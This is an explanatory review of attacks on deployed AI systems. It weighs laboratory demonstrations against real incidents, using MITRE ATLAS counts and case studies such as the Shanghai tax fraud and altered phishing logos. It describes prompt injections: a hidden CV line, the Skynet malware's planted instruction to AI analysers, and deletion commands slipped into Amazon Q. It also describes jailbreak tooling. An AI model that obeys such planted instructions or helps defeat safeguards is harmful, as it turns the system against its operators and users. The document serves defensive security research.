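# Attacks on deployed AI systems: laboratory evidence, real-world evidence and the risk of publicity

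## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and what counts as real-world evidence?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system behave against the interests of the people who run or use it, or to steal the model at its core. The model is the part that has learned from data, such as a program that sorts junk mail or writes replies to customers. The system also includes the filters, databases, other software and human staff around the model, and it is deployed once real users or real data depend on it. An accidental failure, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, is not an attack.

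Researchers study these attacks under the name adversarial machine learning. By 2004 computer scientists had shown that small alterations could get spam past simple filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute alterations that fool neural networks and simpler models. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,354 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. That figure measures research activity and doesn't show how many of the attacks anyone has used outside research.

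### Five kinds of attack

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks first by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's goal. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object, with some justification, that this makes the same attack appear several times under different labels. They sort by technique instead and list eleven types. Five techniques cover most of what follows.

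Evasion means altering an input so that a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, gives the wrong answer. For example, a spammer might misspell the name of a drug so that a mail filter classifies the advertisement as ordinary mail. If the attacker computes the alteration, typically by searching for a very small change that flips the answer, the result is an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues use that term more loosely, for any modified input that causes an error. The narrower sense is more useful for judging real cases because it separates computed attacks from those that need no mathematics, such as misspelling a drug name.

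In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data or components from which a model learns, or the documents it draws on when it answers. Suppose the same spammer opens hundreds of mailboxes and marks his own junk as legitimate, hoping that the filter will learn from the votes. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to mount in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they describe all involved systems that kept learning from outsiders after release. One was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in 2016 after less than a day of contact with users. The architecture that Kiribuchi and colleagues assume for a modern system has the same weakness, because data from daily operation flows back into the training environment.

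Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by querying it many times. A firm might send millions of sentences to a competitor's paid translation service and train its own product on the translations. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, this method can't produce an exact copy, but a thief who wants a cheap rival product only needs a model that performs about as well.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel, as text. The attacker supplies text that acts as an instruction against the operator or the user. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that asks the screening software for a top ranking. This is indirect injection, because the applicant puts the instruction in something the model will read instead of typing it to the model directly. Vassilev and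 colleagues compare the weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. For example, a teenager jailbreaks a homework helper by talking it into writing abuse about a classmate, which it would normally refuse to do. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is often the victim in an indirect prompt injection.

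### How much the attacker knows

An attacker with full ("white-box") knowledge of the target has the training data, the model's design and its settings. An attacker with query-only ("black-box") knowledge can send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer can. Partial ("gray-box") knowledge covers everything between, such as having the design without the learned numbers, or the complete model without its training data. Usage in the field is somewhat inconsistent. By this definition, someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose learned numbers the developer has published, usually has partial knowledge, but the NIST taxonomy elsewhere calls the same situation white-box access.

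Researchers assume an attacker with full knowledge of the system because that is the worst case, and a defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against one who knows less. But an attack that works with full knowledge may be useless to a criminal who can only send queries, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call query-only attacks the most practical.

The gap is narrower than it sounds, though. Attacks often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another that does the same job. An attacker can therefore practise on a substitute model. An attacker who succeeds in extracting a model can likewise study the copy. Recent query-only methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But an experiment on a model alone can't show whether a bank or a mail provider would let a stranger submit 1,000 unusual inputs before closing the account.

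### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write a persuasive begging letter is attacking a person, and the chatbot is working as designed. People often group such cases with attacks on AI systems, which inflates counts of those attacks. In their 2024 conference paper *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen found a faked video of Ukraine's president listed in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, though arguably no AI system had failed in that case.

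MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps two catalogues that roughly follow the distinction between attacks on AI and attacks with AI. ATT&CK covers what intruders do to computer systems in general. ATLAS covers tactics and techniques that target AI-enabled systems, as Cunningham and Dotter explain on MITRE's behalf in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). For ATT&CK's October 2026 release, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. This is a clear case of an attack with AI, because AI was one of the tools used against the government's computers. The same release also adds "AI-focused" techniques to ATT&CK, so the two catalogues overlap.

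Some attacks both use AI and target it. A fraudster who shows a computer-generated face to a face-recognition check at a benefits office is using one AI system to evade another. If he shows the face to a person on a video call, that is only an attack with AI.

Jailbreaks are the most important overlap between attacks on AI and attacks with AI. The attacker defeats a model's safeguards in order to use the model against somebody else, so the operator and the eventual target are both victims. Security engineers traditionally ask whether an attacker has damaged a system's availability (it stops working), its integrity (it gives wrong results) or the privacy of the information it holds. Someone who extracts forbidden instructions from a chatbot may have done none of these in any obvious way, since the service still runs, the answer may be accurate and no secret has leaked. Vassilev and colleagues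 therefore add a further goal for generative systems, "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting round technical restrictions that the owner placed on the system's use.

If attacks are defined by the operator's interests, a jailbreak is an attack, because the operator put the restriction there and the attacker set out to defeat it. This definition answers most of a fair objection from Tuovinen and Halunen. They write that bypassing safeguards can be called a vulnerability, but that one can also see malicious use as part of the nature of a general-purpose tool, and any safeguards as arbitrary constraints on it. On the second view, a jailbreak is only misuse. The objection does help to identify two cases at the edge of the definition. A criminal who asks a model for help and gets it without having to defeat a restriction has misused the model but not attacked it. Somebody who strips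 the safeguards from a downloaded copy on a private computer has defeated the developer's restrictions, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an attack, but no deployed system has misbehaved towards its operator.

Attacks on AI systems also need to be distinguished from ordinary hacking. Guessing an employee's password to steal an AI company's billing records is a matter for conventional cybersecurity, but stealing the model itself counts as an attack on an AI system, whatever the method. Even careful authors find this distinction hard to apply consistently. Tuovinen and Halunen require that the weakness lie in an AI component, yet their list of qualifying incidents includes malicious code in a software package on which PyTorch, a machine-learning library, depended. That looks like a conventional software compromise that happened to reach AI developers.

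### Levels of evidence

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports that in September 2025 ATLAS began to label each technique by the evidence behind it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers, or in another demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. A threat actor is a person or group that attacks for its own ends and not as research or authorised testing. The term doesn't require a profit motive or an organisation, so it includes the trolls who set out to provoke Tay.

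The labels apply to techniques, and they do not show how often attackers use a technique or how well it works. A single incident anywhere is enough to make a technique "realized", the top level, even if nobody uses it again. The attempt does not have to succeed, so one failed try by a fraudster would count.

We can therefore split the realized level into attempted and successful attacks. An attack is attempted when a real attacker has tried it, and successful when there is evidence that the system did what the attacker wanted. Whether it caused harm is a separate question. Tuovinen and Halunen set a stricter test than MITRE's, requiring a reliable report of a real event, deliberate exploitation, a weakness in the AI component, and demonstrable real-world harm. Even this test can admit fairly mild incidents. One that passed was the hijacking of a Twitter bot by prompt injection, where the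 harm was that the bot behaved in ways its owner had not intended.

Evidence of attempted attacks accumulates differently from evidence of successful ones. A spam filter logs the messages it blocks, but a message that gets through looks like ordinary mail in the same log. Somebody has to notice the mistake later and trace it to a deliberate act. A long list of attempts with few confirmed successes could therefore mean that defences work, or that nobody caught the attacks that got past them.

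The distinction between demonstrated and realized attacks causes the most confusion. Researchers regularly attack live commercial products. The product, the weakness and the wrong answer are all real, but the attack is only demonstrated because its purpose was to find out whether it could be done. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone with a motive knows of the method, has the means to use it, or has any reason to prefer it to something cruder. Under the heading of evasion in the real world, Vassilev and colleagues discuss both benefit fraudsters who tried to fool a face-recognition service and researchers who evaded two commercial products, Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection system. They say that the researchers' work "did not result in attacks in the wild". Their introduction is less careful. It mentions well-known cases in which altered images have caused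 autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. A newcomer could easily read these as accidents, but the road-sign results came from experiments.

The choice of level can greatly change a count. When Tuovinen and Halunen searched six incident databases in November 2023, they found six incidents that met all their criteria and 27 that fell partly short on one. Most of the 27 were demonstrations by people without malicious intent. Counting both groups as real incidents would have given a total of 33 instead of six. These figures are now out of date.

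### One road sign at every level

In a hypothetical case, someone sticks a few patches on a stop sign so that a car's camera will read it as a speed-limit sign, while a human driver still sees a stop sign.

At first this is only an idea, and an argument that it ought to work doesn't reach the lowest level. It becomes feasible when a research group trains a sign classifier, designs the patches with full knowledge of it, photographs the altered sign from several distances and angles, and publishes how often the classifier got it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe a real experiment of roughly this kind, in which researchers evaded a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on physical signs. However, fooling a classifier on a laptop doesn't show that a car would fail to brake.

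Before calling the attack demonstrated, one would want a test on something close to the deployed system. Testers could, for example, borrow a production car with its normal software, put the altered sign on a closed track and drive towards it. The deployed system includes whatever else the car relies on, such as stored maps, other sensors and the driver, so the camera's misreading is only part of the result. Good evidence would be the car's own logs, the software version and a comparison run with an unaltered sign. Repeating the test on a public road, in a car bought from a dealer, would not change the level of evidence.

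Suppose a road crew finds patches on a real stop sign near a parcel depot. The patches alone could be graffiti. The case for a realized attack is stronger if they match a published pattern, if they appear on several signs along the depot's delivery route, or if police trace them to somebody with a grudge against the delivery company. With such evidence, the attack counts as realized and attempted, even if every van stopped as it should.

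To show that the attack worked, an investigator would need a log in which a passing van's software took the stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and some reason to think the patches caused the error, such as correct readings of the same sign the week before. A crash would be neither necessary nor sufficient, because the driver might brake even though the software misread the sign, and a crash might happen because the driver was tired. If the culprit had sawn the sign off its post, drivers and cameras would both have missed it. That would be sabotage, and quite possibly deadlier, but it would require no knowledge of machine learning.

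The invented culprit could have copied the pattern from the research paper, thought of it himself, or read the paper and decided that a saw was easier. Information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, depend on which of these is common. We therefore need to find out what real attackers have done to deployed AI systems and what changes when somebody makes an attack public.

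## How many recorded attacks were real rather than staged?

The closest thing to a public census of attacks on AI systems is the list of case studies in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue. MITRE labels each case an "incident" or an "exercise". Version 2026.07 has 68 cases, the latest of which MITRE (2026) added on 31 July 2026. Leaving aside the three oldest, 17 are incidents and 48 are exercises. The three oldest appear to be one incident and two exercises, which would bring the totals to 18 and 50. So for every case with a real attacker, there are nearly three in which researchers or testers were trying something out.

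Exercises make up an even larger share of the recent additions. MITRE had 33 case studies in the autumn of 2025 and has since added 35, of which 27 are exercises and 8 are incidents. Only one of the 11 it added in June and July 2026 is an incident.

MITRE has been fairly open about the mixture. When MITRE (2024) announced an earlier batch, it described the cases as "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". Other descriptions of the catalogue tend to leave out the exercises. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from a security-training company, calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, writes of "57 real-world case studies", although about 40 of those 57 were exercises.

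### What the incident label covers

Even 18 is too high a count of real attacks on AI systems, because MITRE uses "incident" broadly. The table sorts the 17 clearly labelled incidents by what happened.

| What happened | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker made an AI system misbehave, or copied its abilities | Tay chatbot; Shanghai tax office; ID.me; Storm-2139; copying of Claude | 5 |
| An attacker tried and failed | Phishing pages with altered logos; "Skynet" malware; Amazon Q | 3 |
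| Criminals sold a tool for fooling identity checks, with no particular victim on record | ProKYC | 1 |
| Attackers abused the software, accounts or files around AI | PyTorch; Ray clusters; stolen cloud credentials; malicious model files on Hugging Face; Postmark email tool | 5 |
| Malware used an AI service as a tool | SesameOp; LAMEHUG | 2 |
| Researchers found an unlocked system | Clearview AI | 1 |

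Apart from Tay, the successful attacks are two frauds, a jailbreaking business and an alleged case of copying. Two people in China got past the face-recognition check of Shanghai's tax office and collected $77 million on false invoices. A man wearing a series of wigs got past ID.me, a company that verifies identities for California's unemployment office, and received at least $3.4 million. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 built tools to defeat the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and let users make sexual images of celebrities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers.

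Two of these need qualification. The evidence against the Chinese companies comes from Anthropic, which competes with them, and is more about what they collected than how much their models gained from it. In the ID.me fraud, the system wrongly accepted a forged driving licence, but its face comparison may have worked perfectly, because the licence photograph and the selfie both showed the same man in the same wig.

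The three failures had different causes. The altered logos fooled the image classifier meant to recognise imitations of well-known brands, but other parts of the phishing detector flagged the pages. Skynet, an unfinished piece of malware, contained a hidden instruction to any AI tool that might analyse it, but the instruction had no effect on the models that the security company Check Point tried. In the Amazon Q case, an intruder slipped instructions to delete files into an official release of Amazon's AI coding assistant. According to Amazon, a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so the attack failed by luck, which is not evidence that the defences worked.

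Of the 17 incidents, only Skynet and Amazon Q clearly involved instructions planted for a language model, and neither attack achieved anything. Roughly half of the 48 staged exercises are prompt injections of some kind, and most of those worked. The catalogue misses some real prompt injections, so it doesn't show that they never succeed. For example, the hijacked Twitter bot that Tuovinen and Halunen accepted as a genuine incident has no case study of its own in ATLAS.

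The five cases of abuse around AI are mostly conventional hacking. In one, intruders took over computers that their owners had left open to the internet. The computers were running Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines. In another, thieves used stolen credentials to run language models at somebody else's expense, and no model gave a wrong answer in either case.

The Postmark case is harder to classify. Somebody impersonated Postmark, an email company, and published a working add-on that let AI agents send mail. Once the add-on had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the impostor changed it to get a hidden copy of every message. This could count as an attack on an AI system, since the add-on was part of the agent and the agent was leaking its user's mail. But the impostor did not have to deceive a model, and the same trick would work with an add-on for any mail program.

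The Clearview AI case should probably not be on the list of incidents. The company sells a face-recognition tool to police forces, and a researcher found that anyone could register for access to its private code. MITRE names the researcher's firm as the "actor" and describes what a bad actor could have done. MITRE's definition of "realized" requires a threat actor, so this was a near miss.

### Why the ratio is not a rate

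The exercises are just as mixed. At one extreme, a security researcher published a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, an AI personal assistant, and 16 strangers ran it within eight hours. He used his access only to warn them, but they hadn't agreed to take part in a test. At the other extreme, researchers at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2, an early language model, from information its developer had published, apparently without attacking any deployed system.

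Case studies also differ in how much activity they cover. The ID.me entry stands for at least 180 false claims. The entry on stolen cloud credentials covers only the first report of a practice that MITRE said was still going on a year later. Among the exercises, four concern OpenClaw alone, and all four date from the same ten days in January and February 2026. MITRE had them in the catalogue by 6 February, and MITRE (2026) lists faster reporting among the achievements of its Secure AI programme. Five more exercises come from a single security blog, Embrace the Red. The catalogue follows what security researchers find interesting at the time, which is reasonable in a reference work for defenders, so the ratio of 18 to 50 can't be read as the odds that a given attack is real.

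MITRE's evidence levels for techniques don't show how many attacks were real, because many techniques are only steps towards an attack. For example, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" has the top label, "realized", but it includes downloading a published model, which thousands of people do every day for innocent reasons. A count of realized techniques would therefore include preparation as well as harmful acts.

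One of MITRE's labels bears on whether publicity helps attackers. The technique "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis" means looking up existing research on how to attack a type of model. MITRE rates it only "demonstrated", meaning that it has recorded testers doing this but no threat actor. The rating is weaker evidence than it may seem that publicity doesn't help attackers, because criminals seldom leave a trace of having read a paper.

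### Eight supposedly real cases

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), examined attacks that others had presented as real to find what was wrong with that description. They counted an event as real only if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that didn't want it, and the perpetrator intended harm. They drew mainly on ATLAS, leaving out cases without a second detailed account and cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay. They then added some prominent papers that describe their attacks as practical.

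That left eight cases, which they checked against six objections:

1. The attacker had an easier way to the same end.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could largely prevent it without changing the model.
4. It took place only in an academic setting, with curated data and without the rest of the system.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or live system, but without malice.
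6. An outsider found the weakness and told the company, and criminal use may be unconfirmed.

| Case | Objections that Raff and colleagues raise |
|---|---|
| Evading Cylance's malware detector | 6 |
| Copying a translation service | 2, 4, 5 |
| Clearview AI's exposed data | 6 |
| A printed patch on a hat, to defeat face recognition | 1, 2, 4 |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | 2, 6 |
| Shanghai tax office fraud | 3 |
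| Bing's alleged copying of Google results | None |
| Fooling a voice-recognition check | 2, 3, 4 |

Only the tax fraud shows criminals making money. In the Bing case, in 2011, Google produced evidence that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results. Microsoft denied copying them in the way described, and Raff and colleagues point out that neither company needed machine learning for what it did.

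The second objection, which concerns what the attacker would have to do next, comes up most often, in four of the eight cases. Someone who wears a printed patch on a hat to hide from cameras also makes it obvious to guards that he is hiding. The academics who copied a translation service copied it for one pair of languages, but the commercial product covers more than a hundred languages. By the paper's estimate, a thief would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times to copy the whole product. The attack on voice recognition apparently needed a room of known size and a fixed distance to the microphone.

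The table doesn't show that seven cases were fake and one was real, because the third objection isn't about whether an attack happened. The tax office lost the $77 million whether or not fingerprints or registration in person would have prevented it. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies needn't pay for models hardened against attack. The fact that cheaper measures would have worked matters for that argument, but not for a count of real attacks.

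The paper's selection of cases also biases its result. Excluding attacks made by human effort alone makes sense in a paper about adversarial machine learning, but it removes the kind of attack that real people have carried out successfully. The paper reports that a deliberate search found no poisoning attack by someone with only query access. Tay was arguably such a case, since its attackers could only send it messages, but the paper's selection rule had already excluded it.

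Raff and colleagues considered theft of a model through queries unrealistic for most purposes, because a thief could as easily build his own and would always be behind the original. That judgement now looks outdated. If Anthropic's account from February 2026 is right, three companies that could build their own models still used 16 million queries for copying, apparently because being slightly behind the leader was good enough for them.

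### What other collections count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, including accidents as well as attacks. MITRE cites its entries as references for four case studies. The two collections agree on Tay, but the database's titles for the ProKYC tool and the stolen cloud credentials use "allegedly" and "alleged", where MITRE writes "incident".

The fourth case is classified as an exercise by MITRE and as an incident by the AI Incident Database. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and an attacker could publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for people to install it. MITRE calls this an exercise because its record describes researchers showing that the trick was possible. The AI Incident Database's entry, number 731, covers invented packages "with potential malware" that developers downloaded thousands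 of times. Both classifications are correct under each collection's own rules. The downloads are enough to count as a worrying event, but "potential malware" isn't enough to establish that a threat actor attacked anyone.

Anyone who adds the collections together will therefore count some events twice and others under incompatible definitions.

### Who notices, and who reports

An attack enters a public record only if somebody notices and reports it. Of the 17 incidents in ATLAS, security companies reported seven, and organisations whose own product or service was involved, such as ID.me and Amazon, reported six. The security team of Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, Microsoft's incident-response team and Ukraine's computer-emergency agency reported one each. MITRE names no reporter for the Clearview incident. No bank, insurer or police force is named as a reporter, although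 the only two incidents with a recorded sum stolen were frauds.

Several attacks went on for a long time before anyone stopped them. Intruders had been using exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months when researchers at the security company Oligo discovered the intrusions. The man in the wigs filed claims for more than a year. Researchers discovered the phishing pages with altered logos in a detector's logs, where other parts of the detector had flagged them. Even a known attack can take years to reach the catalogue. MITRE dates the logo attack to December 2022 but didn't add it until September 2025.

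Some victims may not have had the staff to notice an attack. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Siva Kumar and colleagues of 28 companies in 11 industries, which found only six ready to assign people to making their models robust. They also cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, for the claim that most practitioners were completely unfamiliar with this kind of attack. These findings are out of date, since they predate the general use of chatbots in business, and readiness to assign staff doesn't measure how often companies were attacked. But they help to explain why the early record is so thin, since a company with nobody looking for manipulated inputs would have blamed the resulting errors on the model.

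All of this makes the record too short, while other pressures make it look more alarming than it should. Researchers who demonstrate an attack want people to read about it, but a company that has lost money to a fraudster has good reason to keep quiet. The term "real-world" can also mislead. EchoLeak was a prompt injection that could have taken confidential data out of Microsoft's Copilot assistant through an email the victim never opened. The paper about it calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product. MITRE classifies it as an exercise, and notes that Microsoft has fixed the flaw and that there is no evidence anyone used it.

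Security companies also sell protection against the threats they report. This doesn't make their reports false, and Norton's researchers, who reported the altered logos, described an attack that had mostly failed. But the commercial interest does affect which numbers get repeated. Oligo valued the compromised Ray machines at nearly $1 billion, which doesn't measure what anybody lost. Sysdig, which found the trade in stolen cloud credentials, estimated that misuse of one model could, in the worst case, cost its victim $46,000 a day. Neither figure concerns an attack in which somebody fooled a model.

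The same commercial interest clearly also gives security companies a strong reason to look for new kinds of attack. The reports that MITRE cites include the "first known attack campaign" against AI workloads, the "first malicious" add-on of the Postmark kind and the "first AI-powered malware". Where companies can see the traffic and are competing to find attacks, a lack of confirmed cases is at least some evidence that successful attacks are uncommon. It means very little when the victim is a benefits office or a bank and the attack looks like ordinary fraud. The record is therefore probably least complete for crude attacks that make money, and closer to complete for technically novel ones.

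In September 2024, MITRE opened a website for reporting AI incidents, in an attempt to capture cases that would otherwise go unreported. It describes the scheme as a way for participating organisations to share incidents in anonymised form. Anonymity removes one good reason for silence, the fear of embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a report against the victim's own account. As a non-profit, MITRE also can't compel anyone to file a report. For counting attacks, the most useful reports would give the number of attempts a company saw over a fixed period, which part of the system they targeted, how many succeeded and what they cost. Published case studies almost never include the number of attempts, and without it nobody can calculate a success rate.

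## Have criminals fooled image, malware and fraud classifiers outside the laboratory?

In the cases that researchers have examined closely, criminals have fooled working classifiers with blurred logos, stolen photographs and disguised words. None of those cases includes proof that a criminal computed an adversarial example. The most direct evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most affect a model's answer, and researchers often use gradients to compute adversarial examples. Some of the team worked at Meta and Norton, so they could describe systems that outsiders don't normally see.

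### Three case studies

The first case study describes how Facebook stops spam with four layers of defence, of which the classifier that examines a post's content is only the last. The first layer looks for scripts and bots, which makes it hard to send many test inputs quickly. The second checks whether an account is fake or stolen, and the third looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users. An image computed to fool a classifier would help only against the fourth. Research papers usually assume a single classifier and an attacker who sees whether it blocked a post and tries again. At Facebook, a spammer whose post is blocked typically can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may bring a ban one day and a delay the next. The case study describes the design from the inside and doesn't give the number of attacks that got through.

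The second case study comes closer to a count. A security company's phishing detector uses several image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. When its score for a page is uncertain, the page goes to a human analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues found 9,174 uncertain results from July 2022 for the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had 100 that might conceivably be adversarial examples. They then worked out what had confused the detector each time.

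The alterations were crude. Phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it or other parts of the page on 20, and left the company's name out on 16. Phishers have used such tricks against text-reading software for decades, and the researchers saw little in common with computed adversarial examples. They aren't certain, because it is extremely difficult to tell from a finished page whether somebody computed the change or made an educated guess.

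The sample also makes computed attacks harder to find because it contains only pages with uncertain scores. A very effective adversarial example might have received a confident "harmless" score, in which case no analyst would have looked at it.

This study appears to be the source of the altered-logo case, one of the failed attacks in MITRE's catalogue. Apruzzese and colleagues credit the phishers with "some degree of success". Both judgements can be right, because a page that waits for an analyst to review it may stay in use longer than one that software blocks at once.

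The third case study was a 2021 contest run by security practitioners, and no criminals took part. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would not flag them, without changing how the pages looked. They could see each detector's score, which a real phisher usually can't. Four teams got a perfect result, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the organisers ranked the team with the fewest queries first.

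Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, but that number may not reflect the labour involved. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, about 30 times as many as the winners' 320, but it probably automated most of its work and so may have spent less labour. The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work and finished on the last day. The person in third place worked alone and was done by day 12. The contest recorded elapsed days and not hours of work, so the exact effort each team spent is unknown.

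Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a similar contest from 2020, with malware detectors as the targets. The winning defenders had prepared their detector for repeated probing, and it stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by disguising them with a simple, known technique. A complex detector hardened against computed attacks can therefore still fail against an expert using an old method.

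### The cheapest method that works

Apruzzese and colleagues explain these results with economics. An attacker will try to evade a detector only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and will prefer the cheapest method that works. Most spam posts, such as advertisements for counterfeit sunglasses, earn almost nothing because few people buy, so a spammer has to post in bulk. Hours spent perfecting one image would be wasted unless the spammer could reuse it thousands of times, and heavy reuse makes an image easier to detect.

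Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related argument in a 2022 exchange that the paper reproduces. He wrote that building a tool that can produce many different attacks, without a common mark that defenders could recognise, takes more resources than working out an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, replied that his group had wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, and had never expected to get past a complete antivirus product.

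Apruzzese and colleagues think the two men were talking about different attackers, and this seems right. Berlin had in mind criminals who attack thousands of customers at once, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker. The economic argument is strong for spam and phishing, but weaker for a patient thief with one valuable target, who needs the method to work only once.

The argument also depends on attackers needing the expertise and time that the contestants spent, which would change if somebody sold a reliable tool for computing adversarial examples. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword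 search will miss cases described in other words, but these results don't support a figure anywhere near 30%.

### Altered images, stolen faces and disguised words

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studies the largest collection of altered images from real criminals. Advertisers of illicit products had posted pornographic images on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that forbid such content. They had distorted the images so that filters would miss them but people could still see what they showed.

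Yuan and colleagues downloaded about 4 million images and built a tool that looked for contact details and for explicit content in the least distorted parts of a picture. The tool reported 4,353 altered images. In an earlier trial 91% of its reports had been correct, so a few hundred of the 4,353 are probably mistakes. The researchers ran the images through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and 35.6% got past all four. This rate overstates how well distortion works in general, because the tool reported an image only if at least one of the four detectors had missed it, which excluded distorted images that all four caught.

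The advertisers used simple distortions. Nearly half of the images had added visual noise, about a third had something covering part of the picture, and many combined several methods. Most were variations on the same material, and one image turned up 4,171 times, posted from 251 accounts. The researchers also looked for images with almost invisible alterations that defeated all four detectors, as a computed adversarial example might, and found none. To test their tool for finding such images, they computed 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model, and the tool caught 196. The negative result is therefore fairly convincing for 2018, when they collected the images, though they tested only one way of computing examples.

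The advertisers had little reason to compute their alterations, because their audience didn't mind a visible blur. Academic researchers usually try to keep an alteration too small for a person to notice, and an attack is much easier without that requirement.

The two people behind the face-recognition fraud against Shanghai's tax office didn't need adversarial examples either. They issued false invoices through a shell company, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, dates the start of the scheme to 2018. According to Raff and colleagues, they animated stolen photographs of other people with deepfake software, so that the faces appeared to respond like a live person in front of a camera.

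AVID nonetheless files the case under "Adversarial Example", and MITRE (2023) calls it "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system". Both labels fit only in a loose sense. The system failed because it accepted a moving picture as a live person. The face matcher may have matched each face to the right person, and the published accounts don't mention anyone computing an input to fool it.

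Companies that sell identity checks still worry about the same weakness. In December 2025 MITRE published a case study from iProov, a biometrics company whose testers combined face-swapping software with a false camera feed. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) explains that the testers completed a remote identity check under a false name. They did so in a test environment, so the case is a demonstration rather than a real crime, and iProov has a commercial interest in the problem. But the method closely resembles the one that worked in Shanghai, and criminals have since offered for sale ProKYC, a tool for fooling identity checks.

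MITRE's own testers used a more technical method when they attacked a commercial face-identification service. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, which summarizes MITRE's record, they combined attacks on the model with conventional steps such as finding valid accounts. They needed ordinary access to the system before they could try to fool the model.

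Spammers have been evading filters for longer than anyone else, and they still do it by disguising words. In more than 200 of the images that Yuan and colleagues found, advertisers had replaced a sensitive term with slang, an emoji or a word that sounds the same, much as older junk mail misspelt the names of drugs. A person can invent such a substitution in seconds. Spammers also learned long ago to get past text-only filters by putting their message in a picture, and neither trick requires any computation against the filter.

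### Tests on commercial products

Researchers have shown that more sophisticated attacks on commercial products are possible. They noticed that Proofpoint's spam filter left information about its decisions in the emails it handled. They used this information to train a copy of the filter, then practised their attacks on the copy. This is much closer to the textbook method than anything in the criminal cases. However, Raff and colleagues point out that the researchers attacked only one part of Proofpoint's system and that the other parts would have continued to work.

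The researchers who evaded Cylance's malware detector reverse-engineered the product and found how it recognised software that it should trust. They then made malicious files resemble that software. The analysis took skill, but Raff and colleagues call the result a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, which Lowd and Meek described in 2005. In that attack, a spammer adds innocent words to a junk email. Antivirus companies sell their products to home users, so anyone can buy a copy and study it. Raff and colleagues accept that Cylance had few good options apart from a more robust model.

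The attack on Cylance is therefore the best example here of one that criminals could have used, though they may not have wanted to. Malware authors already have cheap, ready-made tools that disguise a program's contents, and Raff and colleagues consider these an easier way past modern antivirus software than any method based on machine learning.

Academics rarely attack whole products. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. Some 63% of the papers were about images, and 5% were about malware, phishing or network intrusion.

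### Altered road signs and production cars

Traffic signs offer the best comparison between laboratory systems and products, because researchers have tested the same attacks on both. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. It reported that its signs consistently fooled a car's software in real driving conditions.

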